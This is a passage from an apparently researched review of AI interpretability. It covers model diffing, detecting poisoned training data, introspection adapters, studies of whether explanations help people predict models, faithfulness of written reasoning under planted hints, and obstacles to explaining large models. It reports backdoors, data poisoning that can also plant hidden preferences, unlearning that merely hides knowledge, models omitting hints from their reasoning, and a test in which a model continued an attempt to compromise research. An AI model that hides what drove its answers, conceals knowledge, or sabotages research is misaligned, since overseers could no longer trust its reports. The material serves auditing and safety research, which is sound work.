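After training, model diffing, which compares two models, can help developers look for changes that no one predicted. Anthropic likens it to tools that show programmers only the lines of code an update has changed. Changes in a network's parameters are hard to interpret, so researchers often compare activations instead. For example, a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, learns a single list of features for both models, so researchers can find features that are active in only one of them. Another approach exaggerates the difference between the two models' output scores, which makes rare new behaviours easier to notice.

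A much simpler comparison can be enough when the training data was narrow. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did the following:

1. Run the original model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. For each of the first five tokens, subtract the original model's activation at a middle layer from the fine-tuned model's. The average over all passages is the difference δ.
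3. Insert δ into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a word, and record which tokens the model predicts.
4. Add a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests, and read the answers.

Fine-tuning often affected text on other subjects too, so δ revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, step 3 produced words like "culinary". When the researchers asked this model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist and added δ, it began to write about how to bake a cake. For a model that had learned to love cats from number sequences, step 3 produced "cat" and "kitty".

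The researchers tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each had been trained to state false facts, give harmful advice, express a love of cats, or play a game in which it hinted at a secret word. An AI agent tried to describe what each model had been trained on, without seeing the training data, and another model graded the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant the agent had identified the general subject, and higher grades required specific details.

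| Information available to the agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The activation differences helped a lot, but mainly in identifying the general subject of the training data. An agent that works out that a model was trained on baking instructions may still not know which instructions are false.

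Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can lower its loss by favouring baking at every token, whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the same component from the original model. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning data in all three models they tried and improved predictions of ordinary text in two of them, as expected if the constant bias towards the training subject had been making those predictions worse.

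If this is right, more varied training data should weaken the trace, and it did. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten fine-tuning texts reduced it considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agents no longer averaged a grade above 2. But the models, especially a small version of Llama, also tended to learn the false facts less well, which may explain some of the reduction.

Broad training on chats left little or no trace, and training for a specialised field fell in between. Many auditing studies use models with one narrow, planted behaviour, so their success rates are probably higher than the same methods would achieve on a commercial model. The result is more encouraging for an auditor who suspects that someone has added narrow training to an ordinary model. When the researchers compared a fine-tuned chat model with the version from before its chat training, the agent still identified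 the false facts about as well, even though the comparison also included all the changes from the chat training.

### Comparing neurons

Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They don't need a crosscoder, because the two models have the same neurons in the same places. An auditor can then examine what the most-changed neurons contribute to the output.

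They tried this on models with emergent misalignment, traits from subliminal learning, and backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger). They also built auditing methods that identify the trained behaviour from the model's weights. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had after pretraining, which fits the idea that emergent misalignment strengthens a character the model could already represent. However, Minder and colleagues found artificially strong traces of training in narrowly trained models like these.

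Shone and Dunlap also examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. These models do worse on tests of that knowledge, either because the knowledge is gone or because the model no longer expresses it. For most of these methods, the comparison of neurons suggested that training had hidden the knowledge through a mechanism resembling a backdoor. A developer who looked only at test scores might wrongly conclude that the model was safe to release.

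### Finding a hidden trait in the data

A developer who suspects a problem with the training data can also compare datasets. This is difficult when no single example looks suspicious, as with the hidden preferences in Phantom Transfer. Rosser and colleagues used the poisoned and clean datasets from that work to test GradDiff, a method of searching for the hidden trait without a description of it.

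Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, reports results for four targets, with Gemma 3 12B as both teacher and student. There were 4,000 poisoned answers, each with a clean counterpart.

| Hidden preference | Theme that GradDiff identified |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | British spelling |
| Catholicism | Devotional language |
| Ronald Reagan | US politics |
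| Stalin | Soviet history |

Each theme would point an investigator to the right subject but wouldn't show what attitude the student learned towards it, since a theme like "Soviet history" would fit both data that praises Stalin and data that condemns him. The investigator would still have to question the trained model to find out.

Once they knew the trait, the researchers could also look for the answers that did most to pass it on. According to Barlark, the student at first mentioned the target 63% of the time. Replacing 1% of the poisoned answers with their clean counterparts reduced this to 31% when a new method called SwapMagic chose the answers, to 54% when a language model chose them, and to 61% when they were chosen at random. Generally, replacing answers worked better than deleting them, which agrees with what Luo and colleagues found when they rewrote influential examples.

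SwapMagic, used in reverse, was also the best way to plant a preference in clean data. The methods took a lot of computation. Rosser and colleagues also acknowledge that the test was unrealistically favourable, because a developer with a suspicious dataset will seldom have a clean version of every answer in it.

### Asking the model what changed

The easiest way to audit a fine-tuned model would be to ask it how its behaviour has changed. Models can sometimes describe behaviours they have learned, but not reliably. Researchers have therefore developed introspection adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained to help a model answer such questions. A single adapter can work with many fine-tuned versions of the same original model.

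Earlier studies trained and tested these adapters on behaviours that researchers had planted on purpose. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, asked whether the adapters could also report side effects. They collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Many had been trained for purposes unrelated to safety. The researchers gave the models 1,523 prompts from safety benchmarks, in 13 categories such as violence and cybercrime, and had another model score each answer from 1 for no harmful compliance to 5 for the most. The change in a category is

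change = average score of the fine-tuned model − average score of the original

If the original model averages 1.4 on cybercrime and the fine-tuned one averages 2.3, the score has risen by 0.9, so the correct answer is that the model has become riskier in this category. The researchers trained adapters to give such answers, both by choosing between "safer" and "riskier" and by describing the change in words.

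They also redesigned the adapter. With a standard adapter, each layer adds the adapter's output to whatever fine-tuning added, so the adapter has no direct access to what changed in that layer. The new version, DAIA, receives the original layer's output and the fine-tuning's contribution as separate inputs. Both adapters worked to some extent on fine-tuned models and safety categories that were not in their training data, and DAIA was generally more accurate.

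The adapter has learned to predict these answers, which may not come from the model observing itself. Yoshida and colleagues swapped activations between runs to see what the judgements depended on, and found that the choice between safer and riskier came mainly from the original weights in the late layers. DAIA relied more on the changes from fine-tuning than the standard adapter did. An adapter could also get many answers right by learning which categories usually become riskier after fine-tuning, without detecting anything about the model in question. Yoshida and colleagues suggest using the answers as a first check before full safety testing. DAIA also works only with forms of fine-tuning, such as LoRA, that keep the new parameters separate from the original ones.

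## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

A correct explanation of why a model gave one answer is of little practical use to an engineer who still can't tell how the model will answer the next question. Researchers measure this usefulness by having people predict a model's outputs. Most of the experiments described here found small benefits or none, and in one series, showing people how a model worked made them worse at correcting one of its mistakes.

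### The standard experiment

The usual design adapts Doshi-Velez and Kim's two tests. People study some inputs and the model's outputs, then predict its outputs on new inputs (the forward test) or on altered versions of the same inputs (the counterfactual test). Either a second group does the same task with explanations, or the same people predict again after reading explanations. The difference in accuracy measures how much the explanations helped.

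The explanation must not give away the answer. If people have to predict whom a model will name as mayor of Ostley, and the explanation reads "the model relied on the sentence about Mayor Varrow", they can answer correctly without learning anything about the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that in three earlier studies, people made predictions about the same examples that had been explained to them. Hase and Bansal therefore used separate examples for explanation and prediction in their forward test. In their counterfactual test, the explanation covered only the original input. Written explanations are especially likely to give away the answer because they often state their conclusion, so when *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tests predictions, it reveals only which parts of the input mattered.

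People can also predict a model's answers well by ignoring the model and giving the right answer. If a model is correct 90% of the time, someone who knows the subject can predict its answers with 90% accuracy. Hase and Bansal chose examples on which the model was wrong half the time, so this strategy would score only 50%.

### Early experiments with people

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates about two small neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students received one of five kinds of explanation:

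- LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input.
- Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the prediction will very probably stay the same.
- The prototype method gives the most similar known example.
- The decision boundary method makes small edits to the input until the prediction flips.
- The composite method combines the other four.

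The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students received the explanations. The first two columns of figures split the predictions by dataset, and the last two split the same predictions by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
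| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these changes, only those for LIME on income and prototypes on altered inputs are statistically significant. With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, we would expect about one significant result even if no explanation had any effect. The margins of error are also wide, roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so the study could have missed real benefits.

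The students' ratings of the explanations did not reliably show how much the explanations helped. For film reviews, they rated LIME highest, although it raised accuracy by only a point. In one failure, the network had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was only the word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced that word with "teary" and made other changes. Anchor's rule therefore no longer applied, and the students could not tell from it that the prediction would become negative.

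Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran larger experiments, with 3,800 participants in total. People guessed a model's prediction of the price of a New York apartment, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment, and people either saw its formula or did not. Its predictions were the same in all four conditions, so only the presentation could affect the results.

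In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were worst, even though nothing was hidden from them. Seeing the simple formula did not make people follow the model more closely, although on ordinary apartments they would have been more accurate if they had accepted its predictions.

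The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see this formula corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment, the difference between the groups almost disappeared when a note pointed out unusual apartments. People who saw the formula also corrected errors better when they had estimated all the prices before learning about the model. So people who can predict a model can still miss its mistakes if they don't notice that a case is unusual.

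### Generalising from a few answers

Many people never see an explanation of a language model and instead ask it a few questions, then judge from the answers what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied this with an online survey. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 such examples from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate.

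The researchers trained a small language model on the survey to estimate what people would believe about new pairs of questions. They then compared these beliefs with the actual answers of eight large models, using the score

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the large model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's estimated belief that it will, and α is the weight on wrong answers. Someone who relies on a model only when at least 50% sure the answer will be right has α = 1, and someone who needs to be 99% sure has α = 99. Dividing the average by its highest possible value gives a result between 0 and 1.

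| Model | Must be 50% sure | Must be 90% sure | Must be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when mistakes had little weight in the score, and the worst when they had a lot. At α = 99, almost the whole score comes from questions the model got wrong. A score of 0.379 therefore means that people would give GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on those questions, compared with 61% for Alpaca. The difference is very small, and it is based on estimated beliefs and 500 pairs of questions.

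Vafa and colleagues attribute the result to false confidence. A strong model gives more impressive answers, and people expect it to do equally well on questions that look similar or easier. Llama 2, for example, correctly tracked players' positions in a puzzle about a soccer match, then failed on an almost identical puzzle. The models in this study are old, and people's expectations may have changed as they used newer ones.

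### Models' explanations of their own answers

A language model can also explain its answer in words. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested how these explanations affected 28 volunteers' predictions. Each volunteer saw a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how GPT-4 would answer an altered question, first without its explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5.

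People made only about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, a gain that could be due to chance. They still became much more confident in their predictions, though some of that increase may have come from considering the same question twice.

The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it included a criterion that also applied to the altered question, but not when the altered question changed a condition missing from the explanation. Sometimes a plausible but irrelevant detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. One volunteer reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

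Hong and Roth also used language models as judges in place of people. Explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger judge's by about 15. On the questions that people had answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so results from AI judges may not apply to people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also warns that AI judges can bypass the explanation.

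The largest recent tests nevertheless rely on AI judges. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The questions described, for instance, a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might quit. The altered version was usually another real case from the same dataset that differed in one or two features. Five other models predicted the answers, and the researchers calculated

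gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, they remove a quarter of the errors, so the gain is 0.05/0.20 = 25%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on which model wrote the explanations. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

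However, in 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. Its explanation was that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. Someone who believed this would have predicted that it would also continue when the researchers swapped the men and women, but it chose to swerve.

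Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, reached a less encouraging result with explanations drawn from a model's activations. They had an AI agent find surprising behaviour in real conversations and then edit the prompts to find its cause. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce. After the agent renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 did, so the names had probably caused the error.

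A second AI agent then read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. It did no better when it could also use sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but almost never how one affected the other. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time. The same kinds of tools had helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had planted through narrow fine-tuning.

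Karvonen and colleagues had more success training models on the results of such experiments. The models became better at predicting how an edit would change their own behaviour, even in kinds of test they had not trained on. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results.

The two studies use different kinds of cases as well as different sources of explanations. A case in Mayne's datasets has a short list of features, so an explanation that names the important ones rules out many possibilities. A real conversation contains far more that could have affected the answer, and Karvonen and colleagues deliberately looked for surprising behaviour. Explanations may therefore help less when people most need them.

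### Written reasoning and planted hints

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This text would be a useful explanation if it always mentioned what determined the answer. To test whether it does, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

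Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues (not the team that introduced persona vectors) in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, and the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. The next table covers eight of the models. The second column is based on Claude Sonnet 4's judgments of whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The last two columns come from a cruder search for keywords such as "professor".

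| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint | Keyword in the reasoning | Keyword in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
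| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

The other four models acknowledged the hint 56% to 63% of the time. Larger models were not consistently better.

DeepSeek-R1's rate is almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests this is because the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, or the model had changed since the earlier test. Changing only the scoring method, to a combination of keyword rules and three other judges, raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6% and moved Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place to first. These percentages are therefore better for comparing conditions within one study than for stating how honest a model's reasoning is.

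How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on the kind of hint. In Young's tests, models acknowledged a hint 79% of the time when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but 36% of the time when it was presented as the model's own earlier choice. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found rates of 1% to 3% for leaked answers, but above 80% for correct hints in the form of an equation. A model can copy a leaked answer, whereas an equation gives it something to work through in its reasoning.

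A model may also switch to the hinted option by chance, because the same input can produce different outputs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should account for this variation. Young used settings that reduce the variation, but ran each question only once with each hint.

Someone who reads only the final answer will miss most of these influences. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the final answer mentioned the hint in only about a third of 10,506 influenced responses. Another 55.4% mentioned it only in the reasoning, and 11.8% did not mention it anywhere.

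Written reasoning can be unfaithful even without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) collected solutions in which a model took an illogical shortcut without saying so. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its own solutions in a separate chat, it flagged a step as illogical in all 13 that people had confirmed to contain such a shortcut. It also flagged 40 of the other 56 solutions, so this is only weak evidence that the model had detected the illogical steps when it wrote them.

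Researchers can also test written reasoning by changing it. Young describes work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut the reasoning of Claude models short or inserted mistakes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on that part of the reasoning. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

What a model does can also differ from its written reasoning. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a set of forum notes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test that placed models partway through an attempt to compromise research. Mythos Preview continued the attempt in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. When it continued, its output was much more likely than that of other models to be unfaithful to its written reasoning. In these cases, a monitor that could read the reasoning would have an advantage over one that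 saw only the output.

Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't help if it leaves out the important steps. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku got from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" within its activations, without writing "Texas". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview includes such opaque reasoning among the capabilities relevant to its risk assessment.

### Convincing explanations and usable ones

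A model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text. Pretraining data contains many justifications that people wrote for their own decisions, so a model can learn what a good justification sounds like. But pretraining doesn't involve checking an explanation against the activations that produced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* also lists flattery, hallucination and bias as reasons a coherent explanation may mislead.

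Readers usually can't make this comparison either. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) notes that researchers have the same difficulty, so they test faithfulness indirectly. A reader may accept an explanation because it gives the reasons a person would have had. The citations that models added to answers from memory had a similar effect, because they looked like reasons even though the answers did not depend on them.

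A faithful explanation can also fail because it gives people more information than they can use. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), 1,000 people tried to work out the predictions of simple models whose workings were fully visible. They were less accurate when a model required more operations. People had the same difficulty with the eight-feature price formula. A large language model performs billions of operations for every token.

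Shortening an explanation doesn't solve this if it is in the wrong terms. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who learns that "layers 7 and 9 interact together". Even if this is true, the developer can't use it to predict which inputs will cause the next failure. Similarly, a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and may not be able to tell from a list of influential pixels.

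## What stands in the way of explaining the largest models?

Nobody can yet explain most of what the largest language models do. Some obstacles would remain even with unlimited computing power and full access to the models. Others come from how much computing power the calculations need or from companies' decisions about what to publish.

### Many explanations for one behaviour

Even an explanation in terms people can use may be one of many that fit the model equally well. For example, the function XOR takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is "A or B, but not both", and another is "only A, or only B". The two methods have different intermediate steps but always give the same output.

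| A | B | A or B | A and B | Only A | Only B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Looking inside a network does not always reveal which steps it takes, because more than one interpretation can fit all the data. Suppose a neuron adds inputs A and B, so that its activation is 0, 1, 1 and 2 in the four rows. Someone who counts any activation above 0.5 as "on" will conclude that the neuron computes "A or B", while someone who sets the threshold at 1.5 will conclude that it computes "A and B".

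Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations can fit one small network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched for explanations in two ways:

1. Start with a circuit. They kept part of the network, removed the rest and checked whether the remaining part still computed XOR. There were 85 circuits that did so perfectly. They then looked for logical steps that matched the neurons' activations, and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.
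2. Start with an algorithm. They looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they set a step to the value it would have had on another input, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and compared the outputs. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

No network had only one circuit interpretation, and the number grew quickly with the size of the network. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the researchers left out the largest circuits to keep the search manageable.

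It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Training a network on up to four logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, and a language model learns far more than four tasks. Researchers can also test a language model on a huge variety of inputs, which gives them more chances to tell explanations apart. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not solve the problem.

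One reply is that an explanation only has to work for the change someone wants to make. When researchers replaced Claude's "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". An explanation based on these features is good enough for that kind of change, even if a different explanation would also fit. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute involving this reply. Makelov and colleagues had warned that changing an activation can work through a dormant pathway, which the model does not normally use, and so give a false picture of how the model works. Wu and colleagues answered that explanations from their method could still be used to predict and control the model's behaviour.

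The reply is convincing when people can test the intervention they plan to make. It is weaker when nobody can run the test and people must rely on an explanation instead, because two explanations that predict the same results for every intervention tried so far may predict different results for the next. Non-uniqueness is an obstacle in principle to finding the one true explanation, and more computing power would only turn up more candidates. Like the impossibility theorems for attribution scores, it rules out a general guarantee, but some explanations can still be useful.

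### Showing that a behaviour is absent

One example is enough to show that a model can do something, but showing that it never does requires an argument that covers every input, which a partial explanation of the model cannot provide. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a coding model inserts security flaws when it sees a secret phrase. Finding a feature that detects the phrase and promotes flawed code would settle the question. But if the auditor has explained 99% of the model's activity and found no such feature, the mechanism could still be in the other 1%.

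A good average score can hide a large error on a rare input. Suppose researchers replace a model's activations with the version given by an explanation, and the loss rises by only 0.001 on average. The explanation might be slightly wrong on every text, or it might be exactly right on 9,999 texts out of 10,000 and raise the loss by 10 on the last one. A hidden behaviour with a rare trigger would look like the second case.

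Testing the model's outputs has a similar limit. If a behaviour occurs with probability p on each prompt, the chance that n independent prompts all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a model fails on a fraction p of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests falls to 5% when np is about 3. After 10,000 tests without a failure, an auditor can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 300,000 failures in a billion prompts. This limit applies only to prompts like the ones tested, so it doesn't cover an attacker who knows a secret phrase that triggers the failure and uses it every time.

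Some researchers aim to understand neural networks fully, a goal that Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A reader who commented on the essay doubts that anyone can reach this goal, because no person can keep all the detail of a large model in mind. Even if people looked up only the details relevant to each question, the commenter argues, they would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model made their answer wrong, which again requires knowing the whole model.

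The commenter once hoped that less strict arguments would be good enough, but became less optimistic because of effects such as self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one part. Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the right answer's score, and a second head adds 2 only when the first is disabled. Disabling the first head then lowers the score by only 1, so that head looks much less important than it is.

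A complete account of a model is possible in principle, because the weights contain everything it computes, but producing one that people can check is difficult. Until that is done, it will be much easier to support claims that a particular mechanism exists than claims that a model is free of a certain behaviour.

### The cost of scale

Researchers have already applied most kinds of method to very large models, but usually with a large part of the problem left out.

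| Method | Example at large scale | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions with EK-FAC (Grosse and colleagues) | 52 billion parameters | Attention weights and most of the pretraining data |
| Several gradient-based methods (Liu and colleagues) | 110 billion parameters | All but 512 training sequences per run |
| Search of a full pretraining set (Chang and colleagues) | 8 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | Learning that happened early in training |
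| Sparse autoencoder (OpenAI) | GPT-4, 16 million features | Activity that the features do not reconstruct |
| Natural language autoencoder (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | All but one layer's activations |

The highest published parameter count in the table is 110 billion, but that figure comes from a speed test. The 8-billion-parameter model is the largest for which the table shows a search of all the pretraining data. A common rule of thumb gives the cost of extending such a search. Computing gradients for D tokens in a model with N parameters takes about

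C ≈ 6ND

arithmetic operations. For 8 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens, this is about 7.7 × 10²¹. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, it would be 6 × 10²⁴, or about 780 times as much. The stored gradients would grow from 87 terabytes to about 5,400 if the researchers kept the same amount of detail per passage.

The search takes about as much compute as pretraining. A company that could afford to train the model could therefore also afford to run the search once and reuse the stored gradients for later questions, but few outsiders could. Checking the scores by retraining would take far more compute.

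Extracting features takes less compute than pretraining, but a person or a model then has to interpret them. A person who spent one minute on each of 16 million features would need about 130 working years. Language models can write the descriptions instead, but someone still has to check them. If Cammarata is right that neurons are already readable, researchers could skip training autoencoders but would still have a huge number of neurons to describe.

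Natural language autoencoders also produce too much text to read. At about 500 tokens per activation, describing one layer of an agent's 100,000-token transcript would produce 50 million tokens, and someone would then have to find the important ones.

Faster hardware and better algorithms will lower these costs, but the models and their training sets are growing too.

### Who has the weights and the data

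Most methods for looking inside a model require its weights and activations. Orgad and colleagues point out that this creates a tension, because safety concerns about the most powerful models are a common reason for doing interpretability research, yet companies often keep those same models closed. What an outsider can learn depends on what the developer provides:

| What the outsider has | What this makes possible | What is still out of reach |
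|---|---|---|
| Only the model's written output | Changing the context and comparing answers | Scores that need token probabilities |
| Token probabilities as well | ContextCite and similar methods | Activations and gradients |
| The weights | Reading and changing activations, fine-tuning, comparing versions of a model | Tracing a prediction to pretraining documents |
| The weights, training data and checkpoints | Influence scores, text searches, resuming training from an earlier point | Retraining, unless the outsider can pay for it |

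Access to the weights can be enough to find a problem. An AI auditor with a natural language autoencoder sometimes discovered a model's hidden motive without seeing the training data. But without that data, it could not have identified which documents taught the model that motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained autoencoders for popular open models, so outsiders can use the method on those models but not on Claude.

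Disclosure laws do little to change this. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, companies must name their main sources, including the web domains that supplied the most content, but they don't have to list individual documents. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires a high-level summary of the datasets. Neither law requires companies to publish the data or the weights. A summary might therefore show that a newspaper's website was in the training data, but it wouldn't show whether a particular report about Ostley was, and nobody could use it to compute an influence score.

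Researchers can do much more with fully open models. Ai2 publishes the weights, training data and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models. In studies that others can repeat, researchers have used these to match the models' answers to training text, to insert invented facts partway through pretraining and watch the models forget them, and to find the preference examples that taught a model to write about dying fish.

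Most of the OLMo models in these studies had 7 billion parameters or fewer. Researchers can't use them to find out which documents shaped an answer from Claude or GPT-6, but they can test whether a method works at all before a company applies it to a closed model. Lack of access is the only one of these obstacles that developers could choose to remove. They might not have to publish everything, since a company could run approved outsiders' tests on its own computers and return the results.

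### The case for complete reverse engineering

These obstacles have divided researchers over what to aim for. Gao gives two main reasons to keep trying to understand networks completely. First, several explanations may fit a model's behaviour, for instance when people want to know whether it is scheming, and examining its internal workings could help them decide between those explanations. Gao compares this to debugging software, where a programmer can print a few values at a time and guess what is wrong, or use a debugger and immediately notice several false assumptions. Second, future AI systems may be very different from current ones, and developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

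Gao also argues that researchers can measure progress towards this goal. They can replace a model's activations with values simulated from written explanations, or remove everything outside a proposed circuit, and see how much worse the model performs. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures Gao and colleagues can think of, so they use weaker measures for now.

Researchers have made progress on the weaker measures. In 2022, researchers described how a small language model completes sentences like "When Varrow and Hale met, Hale gave the keys to". Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out the MLPs. Gao's team can explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. To test such a circuit, they replace each activation outside it with that activation's average on pretraining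 text. A person can often understand the whole circuit in a day.

However, these circuits come from new models that the team trained to have sparse connections, so the comparison with 2022 is not entirely fair. Neurons and connections chosen at random from the new models are also much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. Gao next aims for a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, from 2018, and hopes that patterns found there will make larger models easier to understand. OpenAI acknowledges in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* that this kind of research has so far been less immediately useful than reading a model's written reasoning.

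### The case for solving practical problems

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives as reasons the field's disappointing progress and the difficulty most existing techniques have with large models, long reasoning and agents. The team now starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

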